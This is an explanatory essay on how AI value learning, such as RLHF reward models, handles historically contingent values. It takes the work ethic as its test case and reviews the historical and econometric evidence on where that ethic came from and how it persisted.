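# How Value Learning Should Treat Historically Contingent Human Values

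## What value learning is and why the history of values matters to it

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, judgments or writing, so that it can act on those values. It is part of AI alignment, the wider field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Engineers turned to learning because nobody could write the goal down. A chess program needs only the rules for winning, but no comparable rule defines a considerate reply to someone who has just lost a job, though most people can recognise such a reply.

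In 1960, before value learning techniques existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot effectively interfere with "had better be quite sure" that it is the purpose they want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats this passage as an early statement of the value alignment problem. Wiener's advice assumes that people have a settled purpose, but many values are less settled. People hold them because of particular events and conditions, and with a different past they would hold other values, or the same ones in a different form. Such values are historically contingent. A familiar candidate is the work ethic, the belief that steady, diligent work is a duty or a mark of good character, regardless of what it pays.

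A value-learning system learns its values from particular people in a particular decade. If enough people rely on it, it may preserve those values long after they would otherwise have changed.

### Learning from comparisons

The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT and which is still one of several stages in training newer models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow requests. They then show people pairs of answers to the same request and use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score based on the request. Finally, the first model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring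 answers. People find it far easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one, but their choice shows only which answer they prefer, and both may be poor.

Suppose a user writes that they have a week off and no plans, and asks whether it is all right to do nothing. Answer A tells them that rest needs no excuse. Answer B suggests a short course, or the repairs they have been putting off. To get from people's picks to scores, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If *a* and *b* are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

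P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If 73 of 100 raters pick A over B, the fitted score gap a − b is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 90 to 10 split gives a gap of about 2.2. Scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100, because only the gap affects the prediction. A high score therefore means that raters would tend to pick that answer over the alternatives, not that the answer is good in any absolute sense.

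A real reward model is a neural network, and it has to score answers that nobody has compared. Developers fit it to all the comparisons at once. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty.

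This arithmetic matters for contingent values partly because the Bradley-Terry model treats people's choices as a noisy reflection of some underlying strength in the answers, so the 27 raters who picked B count as noise. A few of them may have clicked carelessly, and others may sincerely believe that a week of idleness is a week wasted, but the fitted scores are the same either way.

If the same question were put to a hundred people who grew up thinking idleness shameful, they might split 27 to 73. The fitted gap would then be −1, the formula would fit these people exactly as well as it fitted the others, and the finished assistant would start recommending home repairs. Nothing in the mathematics marks either result as a mistake. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize preference-based methods in general for containing no information about where a preference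 came from, what justifies it or what it means socially.

Reinforcement learning also assumes that the reward for a given action stays fixed, as it does in the games and control tasks on which the method was developed. Lambert observes that human preferences change, and that they can shift even while one person labels a long run of examples.

There are other ways to learn values besides training a reward model on pairwise human judgments. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goals from their behavior. Direct preference optimization trains on the same kind of comparisons but skips the separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a language model compares the answers, guided by a written list of principles. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but not very biased, while data from AI judges is clean but biased, and leading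 companies still use human data in training. A written list of principles also reflects the period it comes from, because the people who write it bring the convictions of their time.

### Preferences, values, norms and moral truths

Alignment researchers often use "preferences" and "values" interchangeably, but most of the difficulty with historically contingent values comes from the difference between the two. Social norms and moral truths also get confused with both.

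Suppose an office worker has promised a colleague some figures by the end of Friday. At four o'clock she would rather go to the pub than finish them. This is a preference, a disposition to choose one option over another. She also admires people who see a job through, and thinks less of herself when she does not. This is a value, something she treats as worth respecting and uses to judge choices, including her own. The social norm in her office is that nobody leaves before five, and anyone who does will hear about it on Monday. There may also be a moral truth that she ought to stay and finish, regardless of her preference, her values or the office norm.

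A preference always belongs to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates "she prefers X to Y" from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, and the first can hold without the second. It can also hold without expressing any value. The worker who slopes off to the pub may disapprove of herself all the way there. (Machine-learning papers add a trap of their own here, because in reinforcement learning "value" is also the technical term for a numerical estimate of future reward. That sense has nothing to do with ethics.)

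The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules, maintained partly by social sanctions, about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *Norms in the Wild* summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people's preference for following a norm depends on what they expect of others. This suggests a way to tell a norm from a value. If everyone else in an office began leaving at four and nobody minded, a worker who had stayed later only because of the norm would leave too, but one who valued diligence would still have a reason to stay.

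Moral truths are the contested member of this group, because many philosophers deny that any exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) explains, moral realists think that "he has an obligation to keep his promise" purports to report a fact, much as "the cat is black" does, and that some such claims are true. Non-cognitivists think moral claims do not purport to report facts and may instead express attitudes. Error theorists think moral claims do purport to report facts, but that none of them are true. If realism is right, the wrongness of slavery does not depend on taste, preference or common practice. An entire society can then be mistaken about it, and a system that learned that society's values perfectly would learn its mistakes too. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise the possibility of such society-wide mistakes and ask how a society could find its own blind spots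 before it builds them into its machines.

The comparison data record only the first of the four, without the reasons behind it. Edelman and colleagues point out that when someone puts career ahead of relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from the person's own ambition or from social pressure. Choices driven by impulse, addiction or passing fashion are recorded the same way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that treating preferences as the starting point gets the order backwards, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values, often on the spot. The training data therefore leave out the reasons and values that produced each preference.

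The research literature has mostly not dwelt on the point. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% let preferences stand in for them, 91% do not refer to any specific group of people whose values the system should follow, and 53% treat values as static. The last figure is unreliable, because two readers of the same paper agreed on that question only about half the time. The 82% figure for preferences is more reliable, with agreement of about 85%.

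In one paper in the sample, the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, said openly that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labelers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'".

### An AI from 1956

In the summer of 1956, a small group of scientists met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) asks what would have happened if they had built a thinking machine and aligned it to their own mid-century values, and if people had then used it as widely as they use language models now. Freedman answers that people today would find the machine's values repressive, and that it would still be holding them to the moral consensus of 1956.

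In 1956 many American states banned marriage between Black and white people, and employers routinely advertised jobs for men and jobs for women in separate columns. If teachers, personnel managers and legislators had consulted an AI assistant every day that had the assumptions behind these practices, it would have given them sensible-sounding advice in keeping with those assumptions. The reformers of the 1960s would then have had to overcome the assistant's influence as well as their neighbours' views.

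The machine in this story does what its makers wanted, without rebelling or misunderstanding anybody. The trouble comes from how well it does this and how many people use it. Older technologies have done something similar on a smaller scale, and physical structures are much harder to change than opinions. Gabriel and Ghazavi mention the route of Interstate 20 through Atlanta, which the city's mayor intended as a boundary between white and Black neighbourhoods.

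Freedman uses the thought experiment as an illustration, and it is weak as evidence. It also depends on the reader agreeing that values have improved since 1956. Someone who thought they had got worse could describe the same machine as a safeguard. But both readers would agree that the date of training would have greatly affected how everyone lived afterwards, and that no one would have chosen that date for its moral wisdom. This weaker claim is enough to raise the problem. When one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to revise for a very long time, researchers call this value lock-in.

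One solution would have been for the machine's owners to retrain it every few years. Freedman doubts that they would always have done so, because collecting people's preferences on a large scale and training frontier models are both expensive, and proposes a cheaper way to update. Whatever the cost, the owners would still have to decide which values the machine should learn each time they retrained it.

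### Three possible targets

One candidate is current values, the values people hold when the system learns from them. The machine of 1956 would then have the values of 1956, and a version trained in 1976 would have those of 1976.

Another is idealized values, the values people would hold if they had more information, reasoned more clearly and reflected more. The designers would have had to work out, for example, what the people of 1956 would have thought about segregation under those conditions, and then build the machine to act on that.

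The third target is more a way of behaving than a set of values. The system would leave people room to keep changing their values, and would adjust as they did. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) similarly argue that culture, society and major life experiences shape people's values, that values keep evolving, and that AI systems should therefore stay adaptable instead of optimising for a fixed objective. Any version of this target also needs the distinction Edelman and colleagues draw between a change people make because they have reconsidered what is important and a deterioration caused by outside pressure or manipulation.

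### The work ethic as a test case

Racial segregation makes the 1956 story vivid, but it is a poor test of the three targets. Nearly every reader already knows how the values should have changed, so any method that changes them that way looks good. The work ethic is a better test because many thoughtful people today still disagree about whether it is a virtue or a habit that is no longer useful.

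This value is also widely held, so any system that learns from large numbers of people will encounter it. It is documented over a long period, in sources ranging from sermons and advice books to modern attitude surveys. It has also changed over time. Aristotle thought paid employment degraded the mind, a view that is now uncommon, and historians and economists have gathered a good deal of evidence about how attitudes changed.

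The work ethic is also a useful test case because it is hard to learn from behaviour. By definition it concerns the worth of work apart from pay, yet most of the behaviour that might reveal it is paid. A person who works sixty hours a week may think idleness wrong, or may need the money, fear the boss or dislike being at home. A system that observed only the hours could not tell which of these reasons applied. A general-purpose assistant also cannot avoid taking a position, because it has to answer users who ask about sick days, career breaks and retirement, as well as the user with the free week.

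## How the work ethic formed and spread

### Work before the factories

Before the factories, many English craftsmen decided for themselves how long to work each day. The historian Thompson (1967), in *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism*, calls this way of working task-orientation. People worked until they finished the job in hand, then stopped. They worked long days when a thunderstorm threatened the harvest and short days when they had no orders, and they drew no sharp line between working and passing the time.

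Thompson cites the diary that Cornelius Ashworth, a weaver and small farmer near Halifax, kept in 1782 and 1783. On a rainy day Ashworth might weave eight or nine yards of cloth. On other days he wove two, and spent the rest of his time threshing, mending his coat or looking after a cow that had just calved. He also took time off for a Baptist meeting and a public hanging.

The week was as uneven as the day. Shoemakers, tailors, potters, weavers, cutlers and many others kept "Saint Monday", doing little or no work on Monday and often not much on Tuesday, then rushing to finish by Saturday. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, the men spent much of the first two days drinking. From Wednesday to Saturday everyone, children included, worked fourteen and sometimes sixteen hours a day. That makes at least 56 hours in four days, so they worked long hours, but not the regular ones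 employers wanted.

Regular farm servants, however, had no Saint Monday. A farming manual of 1636 has the ploughman up before four in the morning and still mending shoes or grinding malt at eight in the evening, though Thompson suspects that real ploughmen loitered more than the manual suggests. Much of the evidence for irregular weeks comes from employers and clergymen who were complaining about them, so it may overstate how irregular they were.

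In one such complaint, from 1681, John Houghton wrote that when stocking-makers got a high price for their work, they seldom worked on Mondays and Tuesdays. Later writers kept returning to the puzzle of why workers would choose free time over more money.

### Weber's religious account

The German sociologist Max Weber gave a similar example near the start of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*, first published as two essays in 1904 and 1905. A farm labourer mows two and a half acres a day at one mark an acre. To bring the harvest in quickly, the farmer raises the rate to 1.25 marks. A worker who wanted as much money as possible would mow more, but this one mows only two acres, because that earns him his usual two and a half marks.

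Higher pay alone would not turn such a man into a steady modern worker. People had to believe that hard work was good in itself, and Weber thought a set of religious ideas had led them to this belief without anyone intending it.

Max Weber traced the work ethic partly to Martin Luther's idea of a calling. Luther taught that God sets each person a task in the world, so a cobbler who does his job well serves God as truly as any monk. This made ordinary work a religious duty, though not a very demanding one, since Luther mainly wanted people to accept their station and do the work that came with it.

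Calvinists added predestination, the doctrine that God decided before the creation whom he would save and whom he would damn. No priest, sacrament or good deed could change the decision. Weber thought that ordinary believers found this almost unbearable and wanted above all to know which group they were in. Ministers told them that they had a duty to believe God had chosen them and to fight off any doubt, and that the best way to fight it off was to work hard in their calling. The work could not save them, but it calmed them, because people who managed to lead a disciplined life could take this as a sign that they were among the saved.

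A week of good conduct could not assure Calvinists that they were saved. Catholics could sin, confess and start again, but Calvinists had nobody to grant absolution and had to stay disciplined for life. Their ministers also distrusted luxury and idle amusement. People who worked constantly and spent little of what they earned built up savings, and many reinvested them in their businesses.

Eventually the religious faith faded, but the habit of hard work remained. Weber's main example was Benjamin Franklin, who told tradesmen that time is money and gave them worldly reasons for believing it. The Puritans had chosen to work this way for the sake of their souls, but Weber argued that by his own day competition forced their descendants to do so to stay in business.

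Weber claimed that Protestantism helped to form the attitude to work that modern capitalism relied on, not that it created capitalism. Parts of this claim are well documented. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter, one of Weber's chief sources, told readers to use every minute "as a most precious thing". The anxiety about salvation that is central to Weber's argument is much harder to document. Sermons and advice books show what ministers recommended, and Weber had to infer from them what believers privately felt.

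Preachers could also urge hard work without believing in predestination. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, rejected the doctrine, yet he rose at four every morning until he was eighty and published a sermon warning that the flesh becomes "as it were parboiled" by lying too long between warm sheets. Weber knew about the Methodists and thought that the need to prove their conversion was real had led them to a similar discipline. That is plausible, but it makes predestination one route among several. Thompson adds that condemning idleness was not new. Chaucer's Parson had already blamed long sleep for lechery, and Thompson finds "a firmer accent" in the Puritans. Economists have since tested the link between Protestantism and work statistically, and they disagree about the results.

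### Clocks, fines and Sunday schools

Baxter seems to have written for merchants and tradesmen, who kept the profit from an extra hour of work. Most mill workers a century later did not, and Thompson argues that employers and their allies had to train them in the work ethic.

In 1700, the Crowley ironworks in north-east England already had a rule book of more than 100,000 words. A monitor kept a time-sheet, accurate to the minute, for everyone who worked by the day. The working day ran from five in the morning to eight at night with an hour and a half off for meals, and Crowley also deducted any time that workers spent in taverns, smoking, singing, reading the news or quarrelling. He believed his clerks were using whichever clock favoured the workers, so he banned every clock except the monitor's, which he kept locked up.

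Josiah Wedgwood, who had no machinery to set the pace in his pottery, used gentler methods. Around 1780 he told his clerk to encourage punctual workers with praise and presents, and to withhold latecomers' pay only after repeated warnings. Wedgwood also introduced the first recorded system of clocking in. Once he was no longer there, the potters went back to many of their old ways.

Some mill owners did not want their workers to know the time. One witness described a mill where only the master and his son had watches. A workman there had also owned one, but the master took it because the man had told the others the time. A former factory boy from Dundee recalled that managers put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night.

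Reformers also wanted the training to start in childhood. In 1770 William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses at the age of four, where they would do manufacturing work and have two hours of lessons a day. He wanted them busy for at least twelve hours a day, whether or not they earned their keep, hoping that constant employment "would at length prove agreeable" to them. Methodist Sunday schools in York fined teachers for lateness, and their pupils rose, turned and walked to their places on successive hand signals from the superintendent.

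Thompson traces the results over three generations of factory workers. Masters taught the first generation that time was important. The second generation campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. By then workers had accepted that time was money and were disputing how much they should be paid for it.

All this is good evidence that employers imposed time discipline, but weaker evidence that workers acquired a work ethic, because someone who arrives at six to avoid a fine may not value punctuality itself. Factory rules also record what owners wanted, and workers did not always comply. Thompson believed that many workers did internalize the discipline, and cited the Methodist congregations of the early nineteenth century as evidence, but he admitted that nobody can measure workers' time-sense.

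Later scholars have questioned how much of the change came from the factory. Thompson suspected that in the mid-eighteenth century clocks and watches still belonged mainly to gentry, masters, farmers and tradesmen. But the economic historian Voth found in *Time Use in Eighteenth-Century London* that even the poorest groups in the city owned timepieces. In *Reworking E.P. Thompson's 'Time, work-discipline and industrial capitalism'* (1996), the geographers Glennie and Thrift argue that people lived with several senses of time at once and learned to live by the clock in many places besides work.

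Birth (2022), in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, objects to calling the older ways of working irregular. Pre-industrial England had a system for measuring work, with hours that changed with the season, and masters used it to pay and discipline workers. For example, a Lancashire wage assessment of 1725, cited in Thompson's own footnotes, set the working day from five in the morning until after seven at night in summer and from daybreak until night in winter, and deducted a penny for each hour's absence.

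A day of this kind varies in length. In London the sun is up for more than sixteen hours in late June and for less than eight in late December, and the gap widens further north. According to Birth, this began to matter in the eighteenth century, when credit and profits from the sugar trade made money available all year round and more labourers worked away from the places whose seasons they knew. Employers then adopted clock time because they could not otherwise agree on what a day's wage paid for. If this is right, work came to be measured by the clock partly for payroll reasons, and talk of sloth and virtue explains less of the change than Thompson supposed.

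Employers in the United States had to train workers in industrial habits repeatedly, because factories kept drawing in people who had grown up with other habits. In *Work, Culture, and Society in Industrializing America, 1815-1919*, Gutman (1973) argues that most Americans had not taken easily to the Protestant work ethic, and complains that until recently few historians had questioned the assumption that they had. The new workers came first from American farms and villages and later from European villages, and each group resisted in much the same way. In the early twentieth century, the machinery maker International Harvester taught its Polish labourers English with a text whose first lesson was about hearing the whistle and hurrying to work.

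An employer who had spent twenty years getting one group of workers to come in on Mondays had to start again with the next immigrants to arrive. This is evidence against any account in which a country acquires the work ethic once and then keeps it.

### Working more in order to buy more

Weber and Thompson both start from people who would not have worked steadily if left alone. The economic historian de Vries (1994) proposes that many households decided to work more because they wanted to buy things. In this "industrious revolution", which came before the Industrial Revolution, families sold more of their labour and produce, and bought more of what they had once made themselves or done without. De Vries later placed it in north-west Europe and North America during the long eighteenth century.

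A family that wanted tea, sugar or a clock needed cash, which it could get by giving up Saint Monday or sending more of its members out to paid work. In a late eighteenth-century Sheffield song that Thompson quotes, a cutler's wife puts this pressure on her husband directly. She finds him drinking by the fire on a Monday, shows him her worn-out shoes and stockings, complains that she has neither soap nor tea, and threatens to bar him from her bed. Weber's mower might also have kept working if the shops had sold something he wanted.

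De Vries's argument requires that people worked longer, but hardly anyone wrote down their hours. In *The Longest Years*, Voth (2001) estimated them from court records. Witnesses at criminal trials often mentioned what they were doing when they saw the crime. If crimes happened at random moments, the share of witnesses who were at work would match the share of waking time that people spent working. For example, if 45 percent of witnesses were working and people were awake for 16 hours a day, they would have worked an average of 7.2 hours a day, counting Sundays and holidays. Because crimes do not happen at random, Voth gave more weight to witnesses from hours of the day with few reports.

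In London and the north of England, about 41.5 percent of male witnesses were at work around 1760 and 54.1 percent around 1830. Voth converts these shares into 2,576 and 3,356 hours a year, a rise of 780 hours, or 30 percent. (The article gives 23 percent, which is 780 as a share of the later figure.) The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 138 to 1,422 extra hours, so men's hours probably rose, but the size of the increase is very uncertain. Voth attributes the increase mainly to the decline of Saint Monday and the old festivals, not to longer working days.

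The breakdown by trade gives some reason to doubt that factories drove the change. Annual hours rose in farming and in trade and services, while in manufacturing they fell from 3,614 around 1750 to 3,028 in 1800, then recovered to 3,430 in 1830. But the 1750 figure is based on only 56 witnesses.

More generally, the records contain too many people whose work put them in a good position to see a theft, such as shopkeepers, and too few people like weavers working at looms in upstairs rooms. The results also apply only to men. In the London trials, women's paid hours hardly increased over the same period, and there is no sign that women kept Saint Monday even in the 1750s.

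Allen and Weisdorf, in *Was there an ‘Industrious Revolution’ before the Industrial Revolution?*, approached the question from the other side. They asked how many days a labourer would have needed to work to buy a fixed basket of goods for a family. The basket contained bread, beans, some meat, beer, candles, fuel and other basics, but no tea, sugar or other novelties. The calculation is

days needed = yearly cost of the family's baskets / wage for one day

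People had money left for new goods, as an industrious revolution requires, only if they worked many more days than they needed to keep up with prices.

To support a family, a farm labourer in southern England needed about 150 days of work a year in the mid-fifteenth century, a little over 300 by 1616, about 250 in 1750 and 391 in 1818. Since 391 is more days than there are in a year, wives and children had to earn the rest. These figures agree fairly well with separate estimates of the days people actually worked. Allen and Weisdorf conclude that farm labourers worked more because life had become harder, and find no sign that they did so to buy new things.

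London building workers, by contrast, needed to work fewer days each year, with the number falling from about 275 in 1600 to 140 in 1750. Over the same period, the estimated number of days they actually worked rose to more than 300. They could have spent the extra income on goods such as tea.

Both halves of this result are less certain than they look. The agreement for farm labourers after 1750 depends on Voth's farming witnesses, who number 19, 35 and 25 in the three periods. Before 1750, the London gap depends on records from estates and households across England, not from London building sites. In the Economic History Society's *How many days a year did people work in England*, Judy Stephenson, who has studied builders' work records, suggests that any industrious revolution in the eighteenth century may not have reached builders. Builders are the group for whom Allen and Weisdorf found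 the most room for one. Campop (2025), a population history group at Cambridge, objects that calculating working days from the price of a basket of goods assumes a constant standard of living, and that living standards changed a great deal.

Allen and Weisdorf also note that the first big increase in farm labourers' working days coincided with the Reformation. In 1536, the English authorities abolished 49 holy days as part of it. Protestantism could therefore have lengthened the working year for reasons unrelated to anxiety about salvation, since labourers whose wages bought less bread each year now had 49 more days on which they could work.

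### Two versions of the ethic

*Hijacked* (2023), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, describes the history of political economy as a contest between two work ethics, whereas this section has so far treated the work ethic as one thing that people either had or lacked. Both versions descend from Puritans such as Baxter. One honours workers and the other serves their employers.

Later arguments for making people work hard and later arguments for treating workers better could both draw on Baxter. He told everyone to work, including the idle rich. Anderson also credits him with condemning the exploitation of the poor and believing in the dignity of labour. On this view, workers have a duty to God to be diligent, and other people have a duty to treat workers decently.

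Later writers separated the two halves, and John Locke's views show an early sign of the split. According to Publishers Weekly's summary of *Hijacked*, Locke supported the interests of ordinary workers for much of his life, but came to think that unemployed people needed harsh punishment and should receive no charity. In what Anderson calls the conservative work ethic, the duty to work falls mainly on the poor, and poverty counts as evidence that they have neglected it. The book traces this version through Jeremy Bentham and Thomas Malthus to the reform of English poor relief, the Irish Poor Law and British policy during the Irish famine. The plainest case is the English reform of 1834, which aimed to make relief for the able-bodied available only inside workhouses, and to keep conditions there worse than those of the lowest-paid labourer outside.

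The progressive version kept the idea that work gives people a claim on others. Anderson traces it through Adam Smith, David Ricardo, John Stuart Mill and Karl Marx to social democracy, and treats neoliberalism as the return of the conservative version. The conservative version's language is still in use. D'Silva (2023), in a review of *Hijacked*, notes that the book came out in the same month that the Australian multi-millionaire Tim Gurner called for higher unemployment. Gurner complained that employees had come to think their employer was lucky to have them, and wanted to "kill that attitude".

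This history is based on what philosophers and economists wrote, so it shows how people justified policies better than it shows what weavers and laborers believed. It also groups the writers in retrospect. Smith and Marx did not see themselves as on the same side of an argument about the work ethic, and a reader may reasonably doubt that they were. But the central observation seems right. Two people can both say that hard work deserves respect when one is arguing for higher wages and the other for lower benefits.

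### The parts of the work ethic

The label "work ethic" covers at least five convictions, and the four accounts explain different ones. In the earlier example of the user with a free week, a rater who prefers the answer recommending home repairs may think idleness is wrong, hate to see time wasted, want to save the cost of a builder, feel that people have to earn their rest, or like to see a job done properly.

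Weber gives the best account of duty, the belief that a person ought to work whether or not they need the money. De Vries and Thompson describe people who worked more to buy tea or to avoid a fine, but neither motive would keep a rich person working. Weber's account best fits the devout and their immediate heirs. For everyone else, the schools and chapels that Thompson describes seem a more likely source of the belief, and they taught many people who had never worried about predestination.

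The account of time discipline, the habit of regular hours and the feeling that an hour can be wasted, comes mainly from Thompson, with Birth's correction about the origin of clock wages. Time discipline needed more enforcement than any other part of the work ethic, and Gutman's work on immigrants suggests that it did not pass easily from one group of workers to another.

Weber and de Vries give conflicting accounts of thrift. Weber's Puritans worked hard and would not spend, whereas de Vries describes households that worked hard so that they could spend more. Both accounts may be true of different people, and sometimes of the same purchase, since a luxury could also serve as savings. A London compositor of the 1820s, for example, had bought a watch for five pounds and boasted that he had pawned it more than twenty times, raising over forty pounds in total.

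Anderson's subject is desert, the idea that rewards should go to those who work. Desert is also the part of the work ethic most likely to divide people who share the other four, since they can agree that effort deserves a reward and still disagree about who has made the effort.

None of these writers really explains pride in craft. It is probably older than the other parts of the work ethic, and it sometimes conflicted with them. In 1700, some of the workers who annoyed Crowley claimed "a sort of right to loyter", saying they were skilled enough to do their share in less time than others.

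## What statistical studies show about the work ethic's origins and persistence

Economists have tried to find out where the work ethic came from and how widely it spread by comparing incomes, city sizes, working hours and survey answers across places with different religious histories. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the studies test different claims.

Weber claimed that Protestantism made people value work more, and many later writers added that valuing work made them richer. Van Hoorn and Maseland (2013), in *Does a Protestant work ethic exist?*, complain that researchers often conflate the two claims by asking whether Protestant places prospered. Those places could have prospered because of better schools, ports or laws, and Protestants could have valued work more without prospering, since a person can work hard on poor soil or for an employer who keeps the profit. A test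 of economic growth therefore cannot settle whether Protestants valued work more, and its results can differ from those of a test of values without either being wrong.

### Whether Protestants were richer, and why

Becker and Woessmann (2009), in *Was Weber Wrong?*, compared 452 Prussian counties in 1871. They found that Protestants had higher incomes than Catholics and attributed most of the gap to Protestants' higher literacy, which they traced to Luther's wish that every Christian be able to read the Bible. Sheremeta and Smith (2017), in *The Impact of the Reformation on the Economic Development of Western Europe*, give the literacy rates as 93.4 percent for Protestant men and 84.8 percent for Catholic men, and 88.8 percent for Protestant women and 78.5 percent for Catholic women.

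Better-schooled counties might have been readier to become Protestant in the first place. Becker and Woessmann dealt with this by using each county's distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the supposed cause and should affect the outcome only through that cause. The Reformation spread outwards from Wittenberg, so nearby counties were more likely to turn Protestant whatever their schools had been like before.

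Becker and Woessmann's *Was Weber Wrong?* did not measure values, which is its main weakness for anyone interested in them. In a comment on the paper, Schaltegger and Torgler point out that it leaves open whether a Protestant work ethic existed, and they find in recent survey data that both religion and education affect attitudes to work. The Sunday schools that drilled children in punctuality also taught them to read, so a high literacy rate may partly indicate how many people had gone through that kind of training.

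Mass literacy also began to develop before Luther in some places. *Causes and Consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016), a survey of research, describes work on the Netherlands, where literacy was already higher than in neighbouring regions by the mid-sixteenth century. The researchers who did that work traced this to the Brethren of the Common Life, a religious movement of the late fourteenth century that taught Scripture and copied books.

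Davide Cantoni (2015), in *The Economic Effects of the Protestant Reformation*, followed 272 cities in the German lands from 1300 to 1900 and found that Protestant cities grew no faster than Catholic ones. He measured growth by population, which is only a rough guide to prosperity. His result is compatible with Becker and Woessmann's, because a county could have had better-paid residents in 1871 without its towns having grown faster.

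It is harder to reconcile with a comparison in Sheremeta and Smith, in which workers' wages bought more in six Protestant cities than in eleven Catholic ones from the seventeenth century onwards. But the Protestant cities include London and Amsterdam, which grew rich on overseas trade, and the Catholic cities include Naples and Krakow. Cantoni's comparison within the German lands avoids most of this problem and deserves more weight.

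### Whether Protestants value work more

Survey respondents may give whatever answer sounds respectable, so Van Hoorn and Maseland measured how much people suffer from unemployment. Someone who works only for the wage should mind unemployment fairly little once lost income is accounted for, while someone who values work itself should mind it more.

One study used answers from 149,462 people in 82 societies, collected by two long-running international polls, the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. All the respondents belonged to a religion and had rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. Among people with similar income, health, age and education, unemployed non-Protestants scored 0.33 points lower than non-Protestants in full-time work. Among Protestants, the gap was 0.13 points (about 40 percent) larger.

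The difference between societies was larger. Unemployment lowered satisfaction by about 0.62 points in historically Protestant countries such as Sweden and the United States, and by 0.29 points elsewhere. When van Hoorn and Maseland allowed for this, a person's own denomination had almost no effect. The pattern fits Weber's idea that the ethic outlived the faith and spread to everyone.

It could also reflect a social norm. An unemployed Catholic in Sweden may feel worse than one in Spain because her neighbours disapprove of idleness, even if she doesn't. Earlier research that van Hoorn and Maseland cite found that unemployment hurts less where many other people are out of work, as one would expect if disapproval causes much of the distress.

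Van Hoorn and Maseland did not test causation, and they acknowledge that people who already valued work may have been more likely to become Protestants. They checked whether the result could be explained by differences in welfare benefits and concluded that it could not. But the classification of welfare states they used leaves out the countries where 87 percent of their sample lived, which weakens this check.

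Surveys that ask people directly about work have found the opposite. Using the World Values Survey, Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart found in 2004 that people in Protestant societies expressed a weaker work ethic than people in many others. Both findings may be right, since a Swede can deny that work is a duty and still feel lost without a job. A value-learning system that relied on her stated opinions would then reach a different conclusion from one that observed how she felt after losing her job.

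Working hours, a third measure, have given mixed results. In *Religion and Work*, Jörg Spenkuch (2017) studied present-day Germany, where the religious map still partly follows the choices princes made for their territories under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555. Spenkuch used those choices as an instrument and estimated, as Sheremeta and Smith report, that Protestantism leads people to work about 3.5 hours more per week. But hours are an imperfect measure of values, and the territories may have differed ever since in other ways that affect how long people work.

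Colvin and McCracken (2017), in *Work Ethic, Social Ethic, no Ethic*, repeated an earlier analysis of a 1998 survey and extended it to 2008, when the sample included more than 28,000 Protestants and Catholics from many countries. After controlling for country, they found that the two groups were equally likely to be in work, and that those in work put in similar hours. The same was true when they compared Catholics with Calvinists alone, the group Weber had most in mind, although each survey included only about 1,200 Calvinists.

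Controlling for country means comparing Protestants with Catholics who live under the same labour laws. This makes sense for testing whether Protestants work more than their Catholic neighbours. But if the ethic long ago became common to whole societies, as van Hoorn and Maseland's results suggest, the control removes the difference between societies that a researcher would want to find.

### A Catholic source before the Reformation

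The Cistercians, a Catholic order founded in France in 1098, gave up the comforts of other monasteries for manual labour and plain living. Weber named them as forerunners of the Protestant ethic. In *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (2015), Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues propose that the monks passed their values on to the people around them, starting with the peasants who worked monastery land as lay brothers and the labourers hired to work beside them. Families that adopted these values would have earned more, raised more children and taught them the same habits. In their mathematical model, a small group of such families could dominate a population within 500 years.

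The model shows only that this was possible. To test the idea, "Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic" compares population growth in English counties between 1377 and 1801, since before modern times a more productive county could usually feed more people. Population grew faster in counties where Cistercian houses made up a larger share of the religious houses. Benedictine houses, which were about three times as numerous, made no such difference.

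Cistercian monks preferred remote places, and about a third of their English houses originally stood in or near royal forests, areas where the Crown controlled hunting. Andersen and colleagues therefore used the presence of a royal forest as an instrument, to account for the possibility that the monks had picked promising land. They estimate that having at least one Cistercian monastery added about a tenth of a percentage point to a county's yearly population growth, when average growth was 0.16 percent. Over 424 years, that would leave the county's population roughly 65 percent larger than it would otherwise have been.

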